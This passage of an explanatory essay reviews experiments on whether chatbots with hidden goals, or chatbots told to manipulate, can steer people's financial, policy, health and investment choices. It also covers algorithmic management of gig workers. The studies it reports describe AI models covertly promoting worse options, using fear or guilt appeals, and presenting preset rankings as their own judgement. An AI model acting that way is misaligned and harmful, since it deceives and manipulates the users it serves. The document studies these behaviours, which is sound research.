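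Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, considered a public policy, or compared two invented food supplements. One group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. Another talked to one told to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the studies measure how much a conversation adds to the effect of slanted text, not the whole effect of slanted information.

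The researchers recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they then acted. They counted a switch only among people who had initially leaned the other way.

| Outcome | Slanted cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
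| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave part of a bonus to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots were much better than the cards at changing minds about investments, but had less effect on what people did. The differences in donations and supplement trials could easily be due to chance, and the chatbots had no reliable effect on whether people asked to see a financial or health adviser. The chatbots did worst on health, perhaps because the supplement cards, written as customer reviews, were unusually persuasive, or because the model's safeguards made it repetitive.

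These studies are better evidence of covert steering than of harm. A risky fund suits some people, and either side of a policy debate may be right. The researchers couldn't ethically cause participants real harm, so they used any move in the promoted direction as a proxy for it.

In the policy studies, 30 per cent of the manipulative chatbot's messages contained at least one of the listed tactics, compared with 9 per cent for the chatbot that had only a goal. Yet the two were about equally effective, except on health, where the manipulative chatbot clearly changed more minds. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it tried to blame an outside group. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may resort to fear when someone is already resisting.

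People in India often responded differently from people in the other two countries. For example, they were more likely to act on health and policy, even though their existing views strengthened less. But this analysis combined people who used chatbots with people who read cards, so it doesn't show that chatbots influence people more in one country than in another.

### How close were these choices to real ones?

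In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its studies, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The most obvious difference is the stakes. Sabour and colleagues' purchases were imaginary, and Akbulut and colleagues offered bonuses of a few dollars at most. In the Bayreuth experiment, judging by the fees and the exchange rate, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, and a large investor less than 6 pence. That gave people little reason to check the chatbot's answer. People rejected about twice as many of a chatbot's mistakes when Shaw and Nave paid them for correct answers and told them how they had done.

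High stakes don't reliably protect people from biased human advisers. Greubel and colleagues cite field research in which Indian insurance agents working for commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than others on offer. Other research found that American brokers sold investors the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities.

The choices were also unfamiliar, because the researchers had invented the funds and supplements. Ana knows a good deal about hospitals and how well she tolerates night shifts, so she should be harder to mislead about a nursing job than about fees. But she knows much less about this particular clinic.

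She could also ask someone else. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants in the policy studies from leaving the browser window, so that they couldn't look up the invented charities. In the Bayreuth experiment, a second opinion from the same model without the hidden instructions would nearly always have identified the better fund. Competition between assistants could therefore protect people on questions with a checkable answer, provided that they ask twice and the second assistant's owner doesn't have the same interest.

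Finally, most participants met the adviser only once. The results could overestimate its influence, because people had no time to learn that it was biased. But Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, argues that influence can build up over repeated exposure, so the results could also be too low.

### Do people notice a bad adviser over time?

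People can learn to discount a bad adviser, but they seem to need someone to tell them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, with 420 students, the adviser was an AI that was right in all of the first four rounds for some students and wrong in all four for others. Half of the students were told the correct answer after each round.

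For the last round, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95 per cent on average. The AI then argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had a full conversation with it, these shares gave up their correct answer:

| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

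An adviser can exploit earned trust. After seeing the AI proved right four times, 67 per cent of the students went against something they knew because the AI advised it. Without feedback, it made no reliable difference whether the AI's record was perfect or terrible (bottom row).

The students could often tell when an answer from the AI was wrong. In the first four rounds, even those without feedback adopted its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was true and 48 per cent when it was false. But spotting a wrong answer didn't make them trust the AI less in the next round.

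Feedback offers less protection when people are unsure of their own answer. In an earlier experiment, students had little confidence in their answer to the final question. Even after learning that the AI had been wrong all four times before, 61 per cent adopted its answer, compared with 80 per cent when it had been wrong twice.

A good record helped human advisers less than it helped the AI. In an experiment with feedback for everyone, four correct answers instead of two raised the AI's success rate in the last round from 55 to 90 per cent, but raised the human advisers' rate only from 45 to 51 per cent. When they had to argue for something false, the humans succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the AI.

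Ana's assistant would be harder to catch than the AI in these experiments. Its owner has no reason to slant advice about taxes or buses, so most of what she can check will turn out to be right, while its advice about the clinic is much harder to check. Honest advice may also restore any trust the assistant loses through bad advice. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that repeated misleading explanations from an AI gradually lowered people's trust and that runs of good ones restored it. Most people's overall trust in AI was the same at the end as at the start.

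Customer satisfaction would give a chatbot's owner little reason to stop promoting a worse product. In the Bayreuth experiment, people rated the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Among Sabour and colleagues' participants who discussed purchases, 13 per cent of those whose chatbot had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29 per cent of those whose chatbot also had the list of strategies. Using such strategies may therefore make people more suspicious of an adviser while adding little to its influence.

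People who notice that an adviser is often wrong may still not realise that it is working against them. When Jones and colleagues asked students about the AI that was always wrong, the students thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. A slant pushes every nurse in the same direction, whereas honest mistakes about jobs would partly cancel out, because they would send some nurses to the clinic and others away from it.

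## Does knowing more about a person make AI advice more persuasive?

The chatbots that persuaded people to choose worse funds had almost no information about them. If an assistant could steer Ana just as well without her bank records, sleep data and messages, those data would give the assistant's owner little extra power over her, and Harari's version of the idea would be wrong.

Personal data could make advice more persuasive by making it better. An assistant that knows Ana hates buses can find her a job within walking distance, which gives her a good reason to take it. But if the assistant's owner has already decided to steer her to the clinic job, the data would instead be used to present that job in the way most likely to appeal to her.

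How much such tailoring is worth depends on how differently people respond. Suppose half of the nurses care most about pay and half about working hours. A message about pay persuades 12 per cent of the nurses who care about pay and 6 per cent of those who care about hours, and a message about hours does the reverse. An owner who knows nothing about the nurses can send everyone the same message and persuade 9 per cent of them. If the assistant guesses each nurse's priority correctly with probability q, then

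share persuaded = 12q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 6q per cent

Knowing exactly what each nurse cares about raises the share persuaded to 12 per cent, but guesses that are right 60 per cent of the time raise it only to 9.6 per cent. If a general message that mentions both pay and hours persuades 11 per cent of all nurses, perfect knowledge adds only one percentage point. In a conversation, the assistant can also ask Ana what she cares about.

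### How can an assistant use what it knows?

The simplest way to give a model information about a user is to put a profile in its instructions. Before the conversation starts, software adds text that might list the user's age and job or summarise her answers to a long questionnaire. The model doesn't change. Memory works much the same way, except that the text comes from summaries of earlier conversations.

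The text can also draw on other records, including financial ones. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) note in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that in June 2026 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

Training, by contrast, changes the model or how software selects the model's replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried both in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained some models further on conversations paired with each participant's attitudes and nine facts about them, such as age and party. They also used the same kinds of personal data to train a *reward model*, a separate system that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one.

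These methods use data from many people to learn what tends to work on someone with a given profile. Developers can also train a model on users' own preferences. *Tailored to you* describes a 2026 study in which users preferred the answers of models trained this way to those of models that had only a profile, though people may not act on an answer they like.

### Advertisements matched to personality

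Advertisers tried tailoring messages to people long before chatbots could do it. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three campaigns on Facebook. Facebook let the researchers target people by their likes but not directly by personality, so they picked likes that tended to go with a trait. For example, people who liked *Stargate* were more introverted on average, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" were more extraverted.

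Their largest campaign showed a British beauty retailer's ads to 3.1 million women. Some ads suited introverts and others suited extraverts, and women of both kinds saw each type. The published counts give these numbers of purchases per 100,000 women reached:

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Likes suggesting introversion | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Likes suggesting extraversion | 11.4 | 14.4 |

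Women who saw ads matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw mismatched ones. But a retailer without personality data would show everyone the ads that worked best overall. By these counts, showing everyone the ads for introverts would have led to about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, and matching led to about 15.1. That 11 per cent gain could be due to chance, since the whole campaign produced only 390 purchases. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked on the ads, which is odd because clicking is the most direct response to an ad.

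In a smaller campaign for a crossword app, people who saw ads matched to their openness to new experience were 1.31 times as likely to install it. In a third campaign, for a puzzle game, a calm ad won about 15 per cent more installs from a mostly introverted audience than the company's excitable standard ad. This may be partly because the calm ad was better for any audience, although the researchers report a check suggesting that this wasn't the whole explanation.

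Critics also objected that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. Its system shows each ad to the users it predicts will respond, so the introverts who saw one ad may have differed from the introverts who saw the other. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that such algorithms can undermine field studies, but thought them unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The team may be right, since the same pattern appeared in more than one campaign, but this is weaker evidence than random assignment would have provided. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns that platforms' own tests of competing ads still don't support the causal conclusions that a randomised experiment would.

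Matz and colleagues regarded their estimates as conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single like. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, though ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* says this may have been an exaggeration. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities.

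The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, searched the company's computers and records. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) cites an estimate of over 130 billion purchased data points, about a ninth of what the company's boast implies. The company had built its models mainly with "off the shelf" tools, and some of its staff worried about their leaders' public claims about its influence. The ICO also found that the company had not been involved in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union beyond some early enquiries, although many accounts say it was.

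These findings make the company's claims much less credible, but they don't measure its influence, since the regulator was investigating how the company handled data. A test of whether the profiles changed any votes would have had to compare voters who received messages matched to their profiles with similar voters who received the best general messages.

Language models removed one practical obstacle, the cost of writing a separate message for each person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 people, these messages had more influence than messages that were not personalised. The outcomes included ratings of the messages and people's willingness to pay or donate. Warnings may offer little protection, according to *Warning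 people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. But that study used ratings of political ads, and someone can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their vote.

### Six facts about an opponent

The best-known evidence that personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive comes from debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people argue for ten minutes about questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. They randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. They also randomly chose which opponents were told the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

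The researchers measured how far people moved towards the opponent's side. GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised them by 22 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

Only a direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 can show whether the facts made the difference. The original article reported that this comparison was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error and withdrew it. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49 per cent, with a plausible range from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase. With only about 150 people debating each version, the experiment was too small to settle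 the question, and the researchers now advise caution in attributing the difference to personalisation.

### Personal data compared with other ways to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues used a sample large enough to detect much smaller effects. In experiments later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. A typical chatbot shifted people's agreement by about 9 points.

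The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways: the two training methods, and adding the person's initial opinion and stated reasons to the model's instructions.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Fitting it to the person, average of three methods | 0.43 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Letting a reward model pick its replies, open models | 2.32 |
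| Letting a reward model pick its replies, developers' own finished models | 0.63 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

Personalisation made the AI more persuasive, plausibly by 0.22 to 0.64 points, but no single method of personalising added more than one point in any experiment. A general instruction to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personal data did. Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, so personalisation made roughly as much difference as one or two extra claims.

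Those claims didn't have to be about the person, and many of them were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, fact-checking rated 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. A model that makes many claims apparently gets more of them wrong.

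The debates and the political conversations may not conflict, since the range from the debates is wide enough to include a very small benefit. If the difference is real, how much the AI could say might explain it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. In so little space, the choice of argument matters a great deal, and knowing that the opponent is a retired teacher might help the model choose. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted seven turns on average, long enough for a chatbot to try many arguments and adapt to the person's reactions. Participants in the debates also had to defend a randomly assigned side, which tended to harden their views.

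The relevance of the data probably matters too. A person's age and party may be poor predictors of which facts about housing policy will persuade them, while Ana's rent and commute are much more relevant to which job she should take.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* reports a Google DeepMind trial of personalised advice. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on topics such as setting boundaries and preparing for a difficult conversation. The trial randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal data, one with a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, or one with a growing summary of the person's earlier conversations.

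After each conversation, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. On the first day, both personalised versions scored lower than the ordinary chatbot, by 0.39 points for the questionnaire version and 0.34 for the memory version. The effect sizes (*d*), which divide each difference by a standard deviation to allow comparison across scales, were −0.41 and −0.35. These effects look larger than they would by the usual method, because the standard deviation used here leaves out lasting differences between people.

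On the first day, the memory version had no memories, so knowledge of the person cannot have caused that group's drop. The memory version differed from the ordinary chatbot only in being instructed that personal context was available and that very few of its answers should be generic. Those instructions probably caused the drop, and they may explain much of the drop in the questionnaire group too. The researchers suggest instead that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before they have built any rapport.

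Willingness to act on the advice rose in all three groups during the study. It rose faster in the questionnaire group, which by the fifth day had closed about half of its gap with the ordinary chatbot group. The memory group may have caught up slightly, but that could be chance. Even after four days of collecting memories, the chatbot had not made people more willing to follow its advice than a chatbot that kept no memories between days.

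On the last day, people were asked to list up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip and were paid for each valid one. An assistant offered suggestions, some of them physically impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (*d* = 0.17), but this was one of many comparisons and may be due to chance. If the effect is real, memory made people more willing to take help without making them less critical of it.

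Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details they mentioned rose in every group and rose fastest in the memory group, although that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. A company could therefore gain from memory even if memory never made a recommendation more persuasive, because Ana would be supplying data for later recommendations.

The trial didn't test steering directly, since nobody gave the chatbots an option to promote. It also relied on what people said they would do. The UK trial of personal advice, which found a small effect of personal data, instead asked people weeks later what they had done.

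### The same recommendation, framed for one person

Rahman and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of the clinic's owner, who has a fixed recommendation and wants Ana to accept it. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers had chosen companies for which any ranking was defensible. The AI argued for a ranking picked in advance, regardless of the participant's view, and presented it as its own judgement.

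The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently. In some conversations, the AI matched its *style* to the participant's personality, for example by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. In some, it used *context*, tying every argument to the participant's job, age, income, household or values. For example, it might tell someone who valued stability that they would rather own something that lasts. The order of the arguments and the evidence about the companies stayed the same.

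With context, 59 per cent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35 per cent without it, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Style had no reliable effect. Participants who received arguments tied to their own lives felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. This makes it harder to detect steering through customer ratings.

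The effect was narrower than these figures suggest. Some of the additional changes didn't bring people closer to the AI's ranking. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings shifted by about 27 points in favour of the AI's top choice over its bottom one, with or without personal details. The general arguments were already effective, and personal details seem mainly to have led people who saw little difference between the companies to swap their order. No money depended on the ranking, and participants had no reason to care about companies they knew only as A, B and C.

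Still, the result is better evidence for tailoring than the debates, because the researchers compared personalised arguments directly with general ones for the same recommendation. The participants' age and income were also relevant to choosing a long-term investment, so some may have changed their minds because the AI showed them why a fact about a company mattered to someone in their position. They would then have been persuaded by reasons, even though another participant heard equally personal reasons for the opposite ranking.

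### What nobody has tested yet

The personal data in these experiments came mostly from forms and short conversations. No published experiment seems to have compared an adviser that had years of records of someone's purchases, messages and sleep with an equally capable adviser that had none. *Tailored to you* notes that emails, browsing history and calendars might have different effects. Such records could help an assistant choose when to give advice as well as which arguments to use, but none of these trials tested whether someone like Ana is easier to persuade on a bad night after rent day.

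An adviser could also learn from each reaction and adjust its next sentence. A small experiment in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hints that this might make it more persuasive. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. People moved towards its position in 53 per cent of those conversations, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

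But the chatbot that received these signals also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and the other version did not. The chatbot with the signals asked fewer questions, and that more assertive style might have worked just as well without any sensors. As with DeepMind's memory version, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of telling a model to personalise. Researchers could separate them by giving the model the same instructions with another person's data. If Ana responded equally well to a chatbot using a stranger's heartbeat data, her own data would not be the cause.

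The chatbot also had only six to eight minutes of conversation in which to adjust. An assistant that Ana uses every day could try hundreds of approaches over a year and keep those that worked on her. Adapting to each player seemed to help a little in the reward games, but those players made 100 nearly identical choices in a row. Ana chooses a job once every few years, so the assistant would have to learn from her smaller decisions, which may not predict how she responds to a job offer.

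Finally, hardly any of these experiments involved a decision that mattered much to the participants. The ad campaigns recorded real purchases, but only of cosmetics. The others recorded mostly opinions, stated intentions and rankings of unnamed companies. To test the claim on decisions like Ana's, researchers would have to follow nurses through a real job search. A random half would get an assistant with access to their records, and the rest would get the same assistant without that access. Both versions would favour the same jobs, and the researchers would count how many nurses in each half took those jobs.

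## What has happened where algorithms already direct workers?

Ride-hailing and delivery companies already have much of what the experiments on personal data lacked. They hold months or years of records on each worker, they can learn from dozens of responses a day, and the workers' choices affect their incomes. But these companies also set the pay and decide who gets the next job, so a worker may follow the app's suggestions without believing they are better than their own judgment.

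### From one offer to the next

Suppose Ana's brother Luis delivers meals by bicycle. Companies use different systems and don't publish all the details, but the systems generally work like this. While Luis is logged in, the app records his position, his speed, the offers he takes or refuses, and his customers' ratings. A model uses past orders, the time of day and the weather to forecast demand in each district, and the company compares the forecast with the number of couriers nearby. If a district has too few couriers, the app may colour it red on a map or add a bonus for working there. When an order comes in, the app picks a courier. If it picks Luis, it shows him the fee and a countdown. If he refuses, the app offers the order to someone else, possibly for a higher fee. Either way, the app records his response, which helps determine what it offers him next.

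A map of where couriers are needed is a forecast, and couriers can make it wrong by reacting to it. If a district needs ten more couriers and forty ride there after seeing the map, thirty will find that the shortage has gone, and probably the bonus too. In 2016, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark described Uber drivers who had learned this from the company's map of "surge" areas, where fares are temporarily higher. The drivers advised one another not to chase the surge.

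Noam Scheiber described two other prompts in *The New York Times* in 2017. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes displayed a message that they were a few dollars short of an earnings target, with a prompt to confirm that they wanted to stop. The target was often arbitrary, so the message worked mainly by giving drivers a goal to reach. The app also offered the next trip before the current one had ended, much as a video service starts the next episode. Both prompts were nudges by the definitions used for Ana's assistant, because drivers could still decline the trip or log off.

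### Can workers safely ignore the app?

A suggestion is advice only if refusing it carries no penalty, and a worker often can't tell from the screen whether it does. Suppose the app offers Luis €3 to deliver to an unlit industrial estate, a trip he would normally make only for €6. If refusing costs nothing, he refuses. Now suppose he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that one more refusal will push his acceptance rate below some threshold, and that this would cost him €80 in lost work. The lowest fee he will accept becomes

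€6 − 0.05 × €80 = €2

so he takes the trip. The screen looks the same in both cases, with one button to accept and another to decline. The company also gains from his fear if no such threshold exists, as long as he believes in it. Luis can't easily check, because a quiet hour after a refusal may be a punishment or just a quiet hour.

Drivers do report reasoning like this. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, where drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. In the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts, collected by an organisation that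 campaigns for stricter rules, but courts and regulators have documented penalties too. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised couriers, because its system gave those who missed work less access to future shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to suspend European drivers between 2018 and 2022 without adequately informing them. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber temporarily suspended drivers when its systems concluded that they had taken unnecessary detours or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. The authority also said that a computer had permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies this, says a human reviewed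 every permanent deactivation beforehand, and is appealing. It says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't measure the pressure on other drivers, because if drivers fear deactivation enough to avoid it, Uber will seldom need to use it.

Bonuses are harder to classify. A bonus on top of normal pay is an incentive. But suppose a company cuts its rate from €5 an order to €4 and adds a bonus of €1 an order for couriers who accept at least 90 per cent of offers. Those couriers earn the same per order as before, while the rest earn a fifth less, so compared with the old rate the bonus is a fine for refusing offers. DoorDash, an American delivery company, lets couriers decline any offer but has reserved certain privileges for those who accept at least 70 per cent.

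Advice, incentives and threats can appear in the same app, and sometimes in the same message. The red district on the map is close to pure advice if nothing happens to couriers who stay away. An offer with a countdown is a threat rather than advice if refusing it means fewer offers later. High acceptance rates on such platforms are therefore poor evidence that workers defer to algorithms.

### How often do people override the algorithm?

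Better evidence comes from workplaces where researchers know what the algorithm recommended, what people did and how free they were to do something else.

| Who received the recommendation | How often they followed it |
|---|---|
| Packers in Alibaba's warehouses | 94.2% of packages |
| Zara's managers for countries where it owns the shops | 61.0% of prices |
| Managers of Zara's franchises | 46.4% of prices |
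| Stock planners at an electronics retailer, after a year | Under 20% |

The packers' high rate is probably due more to the job than to trust. An algorithm tells them which items to put in which box and in what order, and these are work instructions, not suggestions. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* separates two reasons for departing from them. Sometimes the packer has a better solution because they know something the algorithm doesn't. For instance, a packer might see that a coat squashes flat. In other cases, the packer can't or won't follow a complicated packing plan exactly. On the whole, the departures made packing slower.

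The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the model had flagged, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Like Asimov's Machines, the new algorithm allowed for disobedience in advance, but it did so by adjusting the instructions to what workers were willing to do.

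Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, is a much clearer example of advice. Each week during clearance sales, software recommended a price for every category of clothing, and the manager responsible for each country set the price. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven sales campaigns between 2010 and 2013, with 374,366 observations. The percentages in the table come from the first campaign, in 56 countries. Zara required the managers of its own shops to use the software but let them override it, while franchise managers didn't have to use it at all. The managers' incentive pay rose with revenue, which the software was built to maximise. A pilot in two countries in 2008 had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent, so the company expected managers to follow the recommendations without being told to.

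Managers often departed from the software's recommended prices, mainly by cutting prices too soon. The software's median recommendation was to leave a price alone, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by 20 per cent. Before the software arrived, managers had cut the price of anything that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, and they seem to have kept doing so. Leaving some stock unsold can bring in more money than selling everything cheaply, but unsold stock is easier to notice than lost revenue. The longer a category was likely to take to sell out, the more often managers overrode the software and the further they moved from its recommended price.

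Being busy had opposite effects on the two groups of managers. For each additional price to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own shops were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers were about 1.5 points less likely, though the franchise result is weaker. Tiredness or overwork can apparently push people either back to an old habit or towards following the software.

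Zara tried to raise these rates by changing the screen. In 2011, it began showing managers an index of the revenue they were earning, which had no detectable effect. A year later, it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 points relative to other managers'. Adherence rose by 15 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by nearly 5 among the most compliant quarter. Chance alone would produce some of that pattern, since people picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time. Zara also changed the screen for everybody at once, so the main result depends on the assumption that adherence would otherwise have changed equally in both groups.

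The Zara figures don't directly measure deference either, because they include prices that managers would have set anyway. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention the electronics retailer as an example of a company that paid too little attention to how its experts would react.

Drivers' choices of where to go have received less study. In 2018, Alice Lu, Peter Frazier and Oren Kislev used a fault that had hidden the surge map from some Uber drivers in ten cities. Drivers who could still see the map moved more towards areas with higher fares and earned more from surge trips. In 2022, Kyogo Kanazawa and colleagues studied Japanese taxi drivers whose software suggested routes where passengers were likely to be waiting. The software reduced the time drivers spent without a passenger, but only for the less skilled drivers, presumably because the skilled ones already knew where to look. It narrowed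 the gap between the two groups by 14 per cent.

### Does overriding help?

Whether people should override an algorithm depends on what information they have that it lacks. Overriding probably cost Zara money, judging by the pilot and by the rise in revenue that accompanied higher adherence, although nobody measured the cost of each override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Giving everyone the same right to override can therefore improve a few people's decisions while making most people's worse.

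An algorithm did worse than managers at assigning cases in an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts lists of cases chosen either by their managers or by the algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists, presumably because managers knew which cases suited which analyst.

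In the same experiment, randomly chosen cases also came with a suggested completion date, which raised timely completion by about 4 points, whereas using software to replace a manager's judgement had made the agency's results worse. The dates may have worked even if analysts didn't defer to the software, since a date helps people plan, and an analyst might reasonably suspect that somebody will check.

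### How do workers push back?

Workers who can't override an instruction find other ways to resist it. A single courier's refusal achieves little, because the offer goes to the next courier. If ten couriers are nearby and each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a badly paid order, the chance that all ten refuse it is about one in a thousand. If each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, it is 35 per cent, and the company may have to raise the fee. In 2021, Bloomberg reported on a group of DoorDash couriers called DeclineNow, who urged one another to turn down anything paying less than $7. By 2019, drivers at an airport near Washington were also acting together. They switched off their apps just before planes landed, waited for the apparent shortage to raise fares, then switched them on again.

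Workers also exploit the way the software measures things. In 2020, Bloomberg found that people delivering for Amazon near Chicago were hanging smartphones in trees beside the shops where orders originated, apparently to get offers a moment before their rivals. Drivers who fear the penalty for refusing a trip also have a reason to accept it and then not turn up. Uber suspended accounts for this, among other behaviours. The company considers it fraud, and sometimes it is, but Uber can't tell from its records which drivers were cheating and which were avoiding a trip they felt unable to refuse.

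Drivers have also demanded the data behind decisions about them. The Dutch fine began with a complaint in France, where the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io had helped Uber drivers request such data. The group now plans to sue for compensation on drivers' behalf.

### How common are these tools, and what do they do to workers?

Algorithmic management in the workplace is now common well beyond delivery apps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. In February 2025 it published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). A later summary, OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives these shares of managers whose firms use each kind of tool:

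| | Any tool | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It covers 15 uses of software, including drawing up work schedules and recording working time. The software need not use AI or even process the data it collects, so a firm with an electronic time clock could count. The figures for evaluation are closer to what Luis experiences. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of managers said their firms used software to reward good performance, and 14 per cent said their firms used it to punish poor performance.

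About 60 per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their own decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those using them had at least one concern. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28 per cent), software whose logic they could not follow (27 per cent) and inadequate protection of workers' health (27 per cent). Managers may not be the best judges of how the tools affect the people they manage.

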